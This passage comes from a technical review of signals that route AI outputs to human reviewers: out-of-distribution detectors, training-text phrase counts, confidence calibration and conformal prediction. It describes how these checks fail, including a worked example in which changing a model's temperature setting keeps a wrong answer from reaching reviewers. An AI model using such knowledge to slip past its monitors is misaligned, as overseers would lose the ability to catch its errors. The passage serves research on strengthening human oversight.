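where p(x) is the density of familiar inputs. A model of the familiar data supplies only p(x). The ratio also depends on p(x|OOD), how common such an input is among the unfamiliar ones, and the training data contains no information about that.

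In their one-dimensional example, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The inputs x = 3 and x = −3 are equally rare among familiar inputs, so a likelihood trigger treats them alike. But the ratio of the unfamiliar density to the familiar density is e^(2x−2), which is about 55 at x = 3 and about 1/3,000 at x = −3. If 5% of all inputs are unfamiliar, an input at x = 3 has a 74% chance of being unfamiliar, while one at x = −3 has a chance of about 0.002%.

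A model that fits the familiar data worse can even be better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the model is a bell curve centred on μ. With μ = 0, it fits the familiar data perfectly, and its likelihood detects unfamiliar inputs with an AUROC of about 0.86. As μ moves far to the left, the model fits the data very badly, but its density falls from left to right across the data, so it ranks inputs in the same order as the ratio. The AUROC rises to 0.92, the best possible. If the unfamiliar inputs were centred on −2 instead, the same model's AUROC would be 0.08. Choosing the better μ therefore requires knowing where the unfamiliar inputs will be.

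The same thing happened with real data. Li and colleagues took the density model behind the Mahalanobis score and gradually replaced the measured spread of ImageNet features with a generic one that ignores how the features vary together. As the model's fit to the familiar images worsened, its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose at every step. With generative models of face photographs, detection of CIFAR-10 images improved at first as the fit improved, then got worse as the fit improved further.

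Density also depends on distinctions that may be irrelevant to the task. If half the training images are dogs of 1,000 breeds and half are cats of 10 breeds, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so an accurate density model scores a typical dog as far more unusual than a typical cat. That difference doesn't help someone who wants to catch photographs of airplanes.

One reply is to estimate the missing half of the ratio. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, fine-tuned a language model on a particular kind of text and used the original model to represent text in general. Their score is the original model's likelihood divided by the fine-tuned model's. With Llama 2 fine-tuned on newsgroup posts, this ratio detected sentences from film reviews with an AUROC of 1.000. Likelihood alone had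 an AUROC of 0.008, so it ranked almost every pair of a post and a review sentence the wrong way round, probably because each additional word lowers a text's likelihood and the posts are much longer.

This is the ratio Li and colleagues call for, with a guess in place of p(x|OOD), and it should work as long as the original model is a good guide to incoming text. However, the test was easy, because plain distances in a pretrained language model already detect text from other domains almost perfectly, according to *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023).

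### Larger models and harder tests

Defenders of detectors also argue that detection improves with scale. A network pretrained on a wide range of images has probably learned features that separate dogs from cats, even if its current task is to sort cats from trucks. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, measured the effect with a Mahalanobis score that uses no class labels. From the smallest to the largest of three versions of DINOv3, a pretrained vision model, the AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.91 on one difficult collection of unfamiliar images and from 0.71 to 0.87 on another. For user requests of types a system doesn't support, it rose from 0.79 with BERT, a language model from 2018, to 0.90 with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. The choice of distance formula mattered less as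 the models grew, which suggests that organisations with strong features needn't worry much about which one they use.

A newer test shows how much the improvement depends on the kind of unfamiliar input. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, searched ImageNet's own validation images for ones that belong to none of its 1,000 categories. They found 655, all of which had been given an ImageNet label by mistake. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, labeled "electric ray". A strong image classifier, using the best of 21 detectors for each collection, missed 65% of these images, compared with 17% and 19% of the images in two earlier collections.

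Rozumnyi and colleagues then tried models that match images with text. Such a model can compare an image with the names of the familiar categories and with a list of other names, and flag it if the other names fit better. With about 19,600 names of similar categories suggested by a language model, the best model still missed 51% of the images. With the true names of the 522 unfamiliar categories, it missed 6%. The features therefore contained almost all the information needed, but the detector lacked information about which unfamiliar things to expect, as the ratio argument predicts.

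Hard tests can be flawed too. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) traced an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents to a mistake in the test. The supposedly unfamiliar class, memos, was in the training data, so the detector was right to rate memos as familiar. After retraining without memos, the AUROC was 0.911. But the gap that sceptics point to remained. Across 19 clean settings, a classifier trained on labelled unfamiliar examples reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it.

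### Reviewers need errors, not novelty

Another reply is that the evidence is sound but not relevant, because a reviewer is looking for wrong answers, and an unfamiliar input matters only if the model gets it wrong. By that standard, some of the failures above are harmless and others are serious. The network trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks misclassified every dog, so a detector that missed the dogs missed errors. If BART's answer for an image caption was correct, failing to flag the caption did no harm. Li and colleagues count a false alarm when a confidence score flags an ordinary photograph with several objects in it, but a reviewer may find that the model got that photograph wrong.

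This defence helps confidence scores more than detectors of unfamiliar inputs. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared many scores on image classifiers of two designs. With both designs, simple scores based on the model's probabilities were best at finding misclassified images. The best kind of score for detecting unfamiliar images depended on the design and on how different the images were from the training data. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned to detect unfamiliar inputs were generally worse at detecting a model's failures. *OODBench* (2026) describes a shift among researchers from detecting new categories towards detecting misclassified samples.

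Confidence scores do not flag errors that a network makes with high confidence, such as labelling a dog as a truck. An organisation still needs some other signal to catch these errors, even an unreliable one.

### Asking an expert in games and robot tasks

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called YRC-Bench, short for "yield and request control". It tests what a trigger is worth to a system that acts and can ask for help, which static collections of images can't show. Plaut, who also worked on the theorems about agents that ask a mentor, is a co-author. In the benchmark, an AI agent, the novice, masters a set of training tasks and then faces harder or altered ones, with an expert available. At each step, a rule decides which of the two acts. The 19 environments are three grid mazes, 11 video games and five robot-arm tasks.

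Each step under the expert's control carries a penalty of α times the average reward per step. The experimenters varied α from 0 to 1 and summarised the results as the area under the curve. At α = 1, an agent that hands over the whole task earns a total reward of about zero.

They trained and tested more than 2,600 policies from 23 methods:

- Three fixed rules always ask, never ask, or toss a coin at every step.
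- One rule asks at random with a tuned probability.
- Five confidence triggers use different summaries of the novice's output, such as its highest probability.
- Seven versions of one OOD detector, Deep SVDD, use different inputs. The detector learns to map familiar situations close to a central point and measures how far a new one lands from it.
- Seven versions of an oracle learn when to ask by practising on the test tasks with the expert, which no real system could do beforehand.

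The expert and the test tasks aren't available in advance, so the thresholds have to come from a simulation on the training tasks. A deliberately undertrained copy of the novice takes the novice's role, and the real novice takes the expert's.

Apart from the oracle, no method came first in more than three of the 19 environments, partly because the five confidence triggers and the seven versions of the detector split first places among themselves. Asking at random with a tuned probability was among the strongest rules and beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. As a group, the confidence triggers clearly outperformed the detector versions in 10 of the 19 environments, mostly video games and robot tasks.

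In three environments, the best triggers scored close to the oracle. One was a maze where stepping into lava ends the attempt, and a version of the detector was among the best triggers there. In the five robot tasks, every trigger scored well below the oracle. The gap was smallest in box packing, where the best trigger scored 0.73 and the weakest version of the oracle scored 0.83.

Danesh and colleagues traced most of the shortfall to the rules themselves. Choosing thresholds on the real test tasks instead of in rehearsal barely helped in most environments, but replacing the trigger with a rule learned by the oracle's method helped substantially in 10 of the 19, which suggests that a threshold on one score is too crude. In 15 environments, the oracle did better when it was given direct observations of the situation than when it was given only the novice's internal features or outputs. This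 fits the sceptics' argument, since a network trained only to do a task seems to keep little usable information about when it will need help.

The result is weaker evidence against detectors in general because the benchmark included only one, with default settings, and the experts were programs. The paper is also inconsistent about how the detector worked. In the main text, the agent asks for help when a situation is far from the central point, but in the appendix it asks when the anomaly score is below the threshold. If the code follows the appendix and high scores mean unfamiliar situations, the agent asked for help in the most familiar ones.

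### An experiment that could settle the dispute

None of these studies tests what matters most to an organisation with a fixed number of reviewers, which is whether unfamiliarity reveals errors that low confidence doesn't. A trial on live cases could. Suppose reviewers can check 100 of 1,000 cases a day. They give 40 reviews to the least confident outputs, as they would anyway. Of the remaining cases, they check the 20 next least confident, the 20 farthest from the training data and 20 chosen at random, without knowing which list a case came from. (A case on two lists counts for both.)

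If the sceptics are right, the distant cases will contain no more errors than the next least confident ones, and perhaps no more than the random ones. Advocates of distance scores should expect more errors among the distant cases, many of them made with high confidence. If the true error rates were 10% and 20%, about 200 reviews from each list, or ten days' work, would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

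The organisation would have to set the features, distance score and threshold before the trial, without using examples of the unfamiliar inputs. Otherwise, the detector would have some of the oracle's advantage. The trial should also span a real change, such as a new product or a new camera, and count new categories separately from familiar ones in new conditions. Reviews chosen by a distance score might be useful for new categories but wasted on familiar ones in new conditions, and an average over both would hide that difference.

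## Whether gaps in the training text predict a language model's errors

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs estimate training coverage indirectly, for example from the density of a network's features, because most organisations can't inspect the training data. But the developers of some language models have published the training text, so anyone can count how often a name or phrase occurs in it. If low counts predict wrong answers, an organisation could send human reviewers the questions whose subjects appear least often in that text, without relying on the model's confidence.

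In 2023, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues reported that language models answered questions less accurately when few training documents mentioned the people, places or other entities involved. Their method had to match every name to an entry in a catalogue, whereas newer tools count the words directly.

### Counting a phrase in trillions of words

A suffix array is an index that makes it possible to count any phrase without rereading the text. Take the text "to be or not to be". Write out what remains of it from each word onwards, and sort the results alphabetically:

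1. be
2. be or not to be
3. not to be
4. or not to be
5. to be
6. to be or not to be

All occurrences of a phrase are now next to each other. Entries 5 and 6 begin with "to be", so the phrase occurs twice. The index stores only the starting positions in sorted order. A program finds the first and last matching entries by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion entries.

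In practice, the units are tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads. Infini-gram, a public search engine built this way, answers queries in milliseconds. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Infini-gram index for a training text of 4 trillion tokens fills about 28 terabytes of disk and takes around 100 hours to build on 128 processors. *The COUNT* (2026) adds ready-made phrase counts for all of Dolma 3, another open training text.

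### Facts that appear only once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why gaps in the training text should cause errors. It considers arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that nothing else in the data helps to predict. A model that has never read a person's birthday can only guess, with one chance in 365 of being right.

The Good–Turing estimate predicts how often facts missing from a text will come up, though not which facts they are. It uses the items that appear exactly once. Suppose a tiny training text contains ten statements of birthdays: four about Ana, three about Ben, and one each about Chloe, Dev and Eli. Three of the ten concern someone who appears only once, so the singleton rate is 30%. If one statement is removed at random, there is a 30% chance that it was about Chloe, Dev or Eli, and therefore about someone the other nine don't mention.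 The next statement to arrive is in much the same position as the one removed, so it has roughly a 30% chance of being about someone new.

If people ask about birthdays in the same proportions as the text mentions them, about 30% of questions will concern a birthday the model has never read. Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower limit on errors. For N training examples, with a probability of at least 99%,

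error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the singleton rate, E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question (364 for birthdays), and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. With perfect calibration and a singleton rate of 20%, the limit is 7.7% for a million training examples and 18.0% for 100 million. For ten examples it guarantees nothing. The paper also proves that some calibrated learner gets close to an error rate of s, so no one could raise the limit by much.

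An 18% error rate on 1,000 questions means 180 errors, more than a team with 100 reviews a day could check. But the theorem doesn't identify which answers are wrong. In its idealised setting they would be easy to find, because a learner that retains everything in its training text makes errors only on facts missing from that text. Real facts are less arbitrary, so a model can sometimes infer one that was missing, and real models also forget some of the facts they were trained on.

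The limit also applies only to calibrated models. Pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text, tends to calibrate models well. Later training can break the link between gaps and errors by teaching the model to answer "I don't know", although most tests reward guessing. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier bound by Kalai and Santosh Vempala gives no information once the training text is large enough relative to the set of unseen facts, unless the facts meet a regularity condition.

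### Phrase counts and wrong answers

Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, tested whether counting phrases in a model's training text can help identify its wrong answers. They used two RedPajama models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and indexed 1.3 trillion tokens of training text. For each question, they counted how often its phrases of one to five tokens appeared in that text, along with key phrases chosen by another language model. They also counted the model's answer and the short phrases within it. The questions came from three collections. TriviaQA and NQ-Open contain general-knowledge questions with no source text, while each CoQA question comes with a passage that contains the answer.

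On the general-knowledge questions, the 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better when the question's phrases were common in the training text, but these counts predicted errors only weakly, with an AUROC of about 0.6. On CoQA, the question counts had no measurable relation to errors, as one might expect when the answer is in the text given to the model. In every collection, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, an ordinary confidence score, predicted errors better than any of the counts.

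An AUROC of 0.6 helps a reviewer only a little. For the system that makes 80 errors in 1,000 cases, the 100 cases ranked most likely to be wrong would contain 13 or 14 errors, compared with 8 in a random 100. This assumes that the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

Up to a point, answers that were more common in the training text were more often right, but the most common ones were often wrong because many were stock phrases or template fragments. A trigger that sends only rare answers to human review would miss these errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) analyses a related problem, in which an association is so frequent in the training text that the model follows it even when the prompt supports a rarer one.

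A weak signal can still be useful if it adds information beyond the model's confidence. Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers to tell right answers from wrong ones, using equal numbers of each, so guessing would score 50%. On TriviaQA, a small neural network scored 77.6% using only the log-probability of the answer. Adding counts and the log-probability of the question raised this to 78.1%.

The measured gain on NQ-Open is much larger, but it is noisy and comes partly from a formatting fault. The best classifier without counts reached 64.2%, and a decision tree with counts reached 73.3%, with standard deviations of 12.6 and 6.6 percentage points over five repetitions. Sometimes the model's entire answer was "Q:", the start of another question, and these outputs fell into a narrow band of counts that the tree learned to recognise. A one-line filter would catch them without the index of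 1.3 trillion tokens that the counts require.

### Acting when names are rare or never occur together

Min and colleagues report far better results with a different use of counts. Their system, QuCo-RAG, decides when a language model should stop and look something up. It has two rules:

- Before the model answers, the system counts each entity named in the question. If the average count is below 1,000, it searches Wikipedia with the question and gives the model the results.
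- After each sentence, a small language model extracts the claims as triplets of subject, relation and object. If the subject and object of any claim never occur within 1,000 tokens of each other in the training text, the system searches again and the model rewrites the sentence.

One test question asks for the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. The film's name is rare, so the first rule triggers a search, and the model finds the right director, Xawery Żuławski. The model then gives his mother's name as Anna Żuławski. Those two names never occur together in the training text, so the system searches for "Xawery Żuławski mother" and the model corrects the answer to Małgorzata Braunek.

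The main tests used OLMo-2, a family of models whose training text is public. Scores are exact match, the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer. On 2WikiMultihopQA, a collection of questions that require several facts, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 41.7 with QuCo-RAG and 29.7 with the best of the other retrieval methods, several of which search when the model seems unsure. On a second collection, HotpotQA, the scores were 35.0 and 29.7. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter models gained between 5.6 and 10.8 points.

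Counts from OLMo-2's training text also helped models whose developers haven't disclosed theirs. On 2WikiMultihopQA, Qwen2.5-32B scored 50.0 with these counts, against 35.9 for the best alternative, and GPT-5-chat scored 59.7 against 51.0. Min and colleagues attribute this to large training texts sharing many of the same web pages and books. An organisation that rents a model might therefore be able to use an index of another model's training text. However, the GPT-5-chat comparison didn't include a trigger based on the model's confidence, because its interface doesn't provide the necessary data.

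### How much the trigger contributes

QuCo-RAG differs from rival methods in its search queries as well as its trigger. Its second rule builds a query from the subject and relation and leaves out the suspect answer. In the film example, a rival method called FLARE detected that the model was unsure, but it searched for the wrong director's name and found nothing useful. It might have succeeded with a better query.

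Min and colleagues removed the two rules one at a time, using the 7-billion-parameter model on 2WikiMultihopQA.

| Version | Exact match | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 20.1 | 0 |
| One search for every question | 23.7 | 1.00 |
| Rare-entity rule only | 27.6 | 0.76 |
| Never-together rule only | 30.2 | 1.82 |
| Both rules | 32.7 | 2.61 |

The second and third rows come closest to isolating the effect of a trigger. Both versions search with the original question before the model answers, but one does so every time and the other only when the entities are rare. The selective version scored 3.9 points higher, perhaps because irrelevant documents distract the model. The never-together rule accounts for more of the total gain, but it was added along with the new query and the rewritten sentence. No test tried a confidence trigger or a random one in the same system, so it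 is unknown how much of the 12-point lead at 13 billion parameters comes from counting.

The exact definition of "rare" seems to matter little once both rules are in place. When Min and colleagues raised the threshold from 1,000 to 10 million, the score stayed between 32.2 and 32.7. Only 108 of the 1,000 questions had an average count above 5,000, so nearly all the questions must have qualified as rare at the higher threshold.

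The paper also reports how often the same model was right without any search. It answered 12.5% of questions correctly when the entities' average count was 50 or less, and 25.2% when it was higher. Ranking the questions by these two groups, rarest first, gives an AUROC of about 0.60 for finding errors. Zhang and colleagues got the same figure with a different model, training text and set of questions. QuCo-RAG's large gains are therefore compatible with a weak warning signal.

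### A search is cheaper than a review

A weak signal is less of a problem for a system that looks things up, because a false alarm causes only a short delay. Min and colleagues accept unnecessary searches for this reason. The 13-billion-parameter model averaged 2.5 searches per question on 2WikiMultihopQA, or 2,500 for 1,000 questions. Sending each one to a person would take 25 times the daily budget of 100 reviews. The never-together rule also doesn't rank the pairs it flags, since they all have a count of zero. A team that could check only some of the flagged claims would need a second score to choose between them.

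The rule misses many errors as well. Min and colleagues took 200 wrong answers each from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA and had a language model mark the false sentences. The rule had flagged 52% of the false sentences from HotpotQA and 47% of those from 2WikiMultihopQA. In most of the missed cases, the two names occurred together but in a different relation, as when a text mentions a film and an actor and the model calls the actor its director.

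A stricter version also required the claim's subject, relation and object to appear in a row somewhere in the training text. It caught 77% to 81% of the false sentences but made 39% to 51% more searches. The analysis covered only questions the system got wrong, so it doesn't show how many true sentences either version flags. The stricter version could flag many, because true statements often use wording that appears nowhere else.

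### Missing facts and facts that models fail to recall

A low count could be associated with errors for two reasons. The fact may be absent from the training text, or it may appear too rarely for the model to learn it well. A rule that sends inputs to human review only when the count is zero can't catch errors about facts that appear rarely.

Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a new language model, measures the first problem. The developers searched the web for pages that helped to answer their factual test questions and checked whether the training text contained them. They had never collected 41% of the pages, and their filters had discarded another 24%. Only 35% were in the final training text. (Another page may have stated the same fact, so the share of missing facts was probably lower.)

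In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and got very different results. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the original passage up to the fact and asked it to supply the missing name or date. To check whether it could recall the fact, they asked four ordinary questions without the passage, two of them with subject and answer swapped. A model passed only if it got more than half its attempts right on each question.

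By this standard, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26% to 34% when answering immediately. Reasoning step by step first cut the failures to 11% or 12%. Model size mattered most for storage. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion.

Rare facts were still harder. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with those from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the first group and 99.5% of the second. Of the stored facts, it could directly recall 63.3% and 84.6%. Rarity therefore continues to predict errors in strong models, even though the cause is mostly poor recall. The gap narrowed from about 21 points to 12.5 when the model reasoned first, which suggests a cheaper first response than human review: let the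 model think longer about questions on rare subjects, and escalate what remains doubtful. (All the facts came from Wikipedia, which developers take care to include, so the test can't show how models handle subjects that their training text leaves out.)

*Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026) found a much steeper effect of rarity. The study asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 who wrote 9,108 scientific papers, and measured the share of names that were invented or missing. That share was above 98% for rarely cited papers and below 37% for highly cited ones. The study used citations as a substitute for counting how often each paper appeared in the training text, and the titles of little-cited papers hardly appeared in two open training texts. The models did well enough when choosing from a list that Zhong and colleagues attributed most of the failures to recall.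 However, choosing from a list is easier than producing a name, and a faint association may be enough to pick the right one.

The same study found traces of a paper's prominence in the activations of open models before they began to answer. If this holds for other subjects, a trigger for human review could estimate how common a fact was in training without access to the training text.

Repetition doesn't guarantee learning. Yandex added fact-rich pages to a much larger training text and saw smaller gains than it expected, which it attributes to each fact making up a smaller share of the text. A model may therefore be less likely to learn a fact that appears 1,000 times in 17 trillion tokens than one that appears 1,000 times in 4 trillion. Training on the original pages plus varied rewrites and question–answer pairs raised scores on an early factual test by 6.9 points over repeating the originals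 alone. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) followed a 1-billion-parameter model through its training on Wikipedia. Between checkpoints, the model learned 8% of the facts that appeared one to ten times and forgot 5.2% of those that appeared more than 1,000 times.

### What phrase counts leave out

A text can discuss something at length without using the phrase that a program searches for. An article on the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, may call them "Buffalo", "the Bills" or "the team". Gottesman and colleagues built an index in which software had linked such mentions to the right entity. For 66% to 80% of entities, the index found more correct passages than plain text searches did. Adding nicknames to the text search made the results worse, because "Buffalo" is also a city and an animal. Zhong and colleagues found that even capital letters and punctuation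 changed their counts.

Among the measures Gottesman and colleagues compared, the number of passages that mention both a question's subject and its correct answer tracked accuracy most closely. A trigger for human review can't use that number, because nobody knows the correct answer before the review. It can only count passages that mention both the subject and the model's own answer, which may be a common mistake.

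Zhang and colleagues found that 44% of the five-token phrases in the NQ-Open questions never occur in the 1.3 trillion tokens, including ordinary ones such as "asked king to send him". Models routinely answer questions whose exact wording is not in their training text, so a missing phrase may mean only that the question is worded unusually.

A language model can make reasoning errors even when it isn't missing any facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten tries it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled out the word and reliably counted one. The two models probably had similar training text, so counting the relevant passages in it would have predicted the same risk of error for both.

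An agent's errors are even harder to predict from gaps in the training text. When an agent edits software or books travel, its input includes files, messages and the results of its earlier actions, and a mistake may depend on how these fit together. The situation can be new even when every name in the task is common in the training text. The studies above counted text for questions with short factual answers or for written explanations, and none tested whether such counts predict bad actions. Min and colleagues suggest that agents could check claims against a training text before acting on them, but that would cover only the factual part of a decision.

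Models also learn after the stage that most indexes cover. Yandex trained its model on 17.5 trillion tokens of general text, then on 290 billion tokens of longer documents, and finally on 280 billion tokens of reasoning and records of agents using tools. The general text included rewritten pages and artificial problems. An index of public web pages would contain little of this material, so it could show a gap that the developers had already filled. An index also goes out of date. Text collected in 2024 can't be used to check a claim about a match played in 2025.

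### Changing one thing at a time

The quickest way to find out what counting contributes to QuCo-RAG would be to keep the search query, the rewriting and the number of searches the same, and change only what triggers a search. One version would use counts, another the model's log-probabilities, and a third would trigger searches at random. If all three scored about the same, the benefit would come from the searches and not from the counts.

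A blind trial like the one for distance scores could test whether counts help direct human review, using a strong model whose training text is public. Reviewers would check answers of similar confidence on rare and common subjects. If 5% of answers on common subjects and 10% on rare ones were wrong, about 430 reviews of each would be enough to detect the difference. A positive result would be easier to explain if the trial also included facts that the training text lacks under any wording and facts that it contains but the model fails to recall.

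Even if gaps in the training text predict errors, they might not cause them, because rare subjects might simply be harder. To test whether they do, researchers could pick a set of facts at random, delete every passage that states any fact in one half of the set, and train two small models, one on the full text and one on the reduced text. Gottesman and colleagues' index makes the deletion practical because it finds passages that refer to an entity only by a nickname or a pronoun.

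## Whether confidence scores and guarantees survive a change in the inputs

A language model's own confidence predicted its errors better than counts of phrases in its training text, which predicted them only weakly. But an organisation that uses confidence to trigger human review needs labelled past cases to check what a score of 90% means and to choose a threshold. Inputs that the training data covers thinly are usually rare among those cases too, so the trigger can pass its tests and still fail on the inputs for which reviewers need it most.

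### Distorted photographs

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ_s (n_s/N) |accuracy_s − confidence_s|,

where n_s of the N answers fall in bin s. Suppose a model gives 600 answers with 90% confidence and gets 85% of them right, and gives 400 answers with 70% confidence and gets 60% right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10, or 7 percentage points.

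Temperature scaling is a common way to correct a classifier's confidence scores. It divides the classifier's raw scores by a constant before the softmax. A constant above one lowers the model's confidence, and developers choose the value that best fits a set of labelled cases.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested whether this repair lasts when the inputs change. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, each at five intensities. Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the intensity increased. The table gives calibration errors in percentage points. The upper quartile is the error that a quarter of the distortions reached or exceeded.

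| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling still helped here, though much less under the worst distortions, and ensembles performed best. On records of online advertisements, where the experimenters replaced some of the categories at random, temperature scaling raised the median error slightly, from 9.7 to 11.3 points. In a test on bacterial DNA that included unknown classes of bacteria, fewer than 65% of the predictions with at least 90% confidence were right, even with the best method.

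*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that recalibration helped current image models on ordinary and mildly distorted photographs, but under severe changes it could leave them worse calibrated than if they had not been recalibrated.

### Language models after training and in new domains

Language models start out well calibrated on familiar kinds of question. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, asked models each question 50 times and used the share of the most common answer as the confidence score. In more than 650 tests on trivia and mathematics, nearly all models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning first.

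Their explanation is that a miscalibrated model could easily be improved. If a model is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident, lowering its confidence on such questions would improve its predictions of the training text, and training tends to make improvements that simple. This applies only to kinds of question that make up a reasonable share of the training text, so the theory gives no reason to expect good calibration where training coverage is thin.

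Later training often damages calibration even on familiar questions. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open models before and after the training that turns them into chat assistants. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, this training and the chat format together raised accuracy by nearly 5 points on average, but also raised calibration error by 15.8 points. The assistants were also more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own rather than the user's, by 16 to 27 points depending on how the experimenters asked. A trigger for human review could use this with little effort by showing the model its answer as if someone else had written it, then asking how likely it is to be right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the damage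 partly to benchmarks, which reward accuracy and ignore calibration.

Calibration gets much worse in a new domain. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice tasks. On four common tasks, the model was right 91% of the time and its calibration error was 8 points. When it sorted bank customers' questions into 77 categories, it was right 55% of the time and the error was 40 points. Fine-tuning on the common tasks plus temperature scaling cut these errors to 4 and 13 points, so the fix also helped in the new domain, but the error there was still about three times as large.

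Training a model for calibration can also make its confidence scores less accurate on new questions. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) trained models on one collection of trivia questions and tested them on another. Models trained with an existing calibration method, even after tuning, had an average error of 11.1 points, compared with 8.5 for models without calibration training. The paper's own method reduced the error to 6.7 points.

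Stronger models are still sometimes miscalibrated. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models that had to find evidence before answering. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried in other material. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports that newer models are not always better calibrated, and that Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question in the test.

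A model can be badly calibrated and still rank its answers usefully. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. Its estimates were far too high, but more often than not they were higher for the problems it went on to solve.

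That is encouraging for a team with a fixed review budget, because it needs only the ranking. However, the ranking gets worse when overconfidence differs between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose familiar answers with 85% confidence are right 87% of the time, and unfamiliar answers with 90% confidence are right 60% of the time. Reviewers who start with the least confident answers will check the familiar ones first, although the unfamiliar ones are wrong about three times as often.

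### How a change breaks the conformal guarantee

Conformal prediction works even if a model's confidence is badly calibrated, but it requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases. If the correct answers to new inputs tend to have higher scores than those to the calibration cases, the prediction sets leave out more of them. For a fixed threshold q̂, coverage is the share of new correct answers whose scores are at most q̂. If q̂ is 0.75 and 30% of the new correct answers score above it, the sets contain the correct answer 70% of the time, whatever the original target was.

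This can happen even when the inputs stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the model and the questions the same and changed only quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, and temperature, the same divisor that temperature scaling uses.

Changing a model's temperature setting can hide an error from reviewers. Suppose three answers have raw scores of 4, 2 and 1, the second answer is right, and the prediction set includes every answer that meets a calibrated threshold of 10% probability. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4%, so the set contains the first two answers and the case goes to a reviewer. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities are 98%, 2% and 0.2%, so the set contains only the first answer, which is wrong, and nobody reviews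 the case.

Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on four benchmarks, in 12 configurations that combined three levels of precision with four temperatures. They ran the models at the lowest precision and a temperature of 0.5, with a conformal coverage target of 90%. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, thresholds calibrated in the same configuration gave 90.2% coverage. Thresholds from the other 11 configurations gave 63.9% on average and 50.8% at worst. On a test of common sense, coverage averaged 91.2% with matching thresholds and 82.7% with mismatched ones. On a test of commands for mobile phones, the mismatch lowered coverage by only a few points. Some mismatches raised coverage above the target, which wastes reviewers' time instead of hiding errors.

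The models were small and the temperatures ranged widely, so these numbers don't predict what a particular large model would do. But the mechanism in the example doesn't depend on model size. An organisation that rents a model may not know when its provider changes a setting.

Doula and Mühlhäuser's simplest fix is to calibrate in every configuration and use the loosest of the resulting thresholds. This restored the target in nearly all their tests, but it produced larger sets and therefore more escalations. If the operator knows the current settings, a better option is to rerun the old calibration cases under them. The existing labels can be reused because the task hasn't changed.

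### Giving more weight to the cases that resemble new ones

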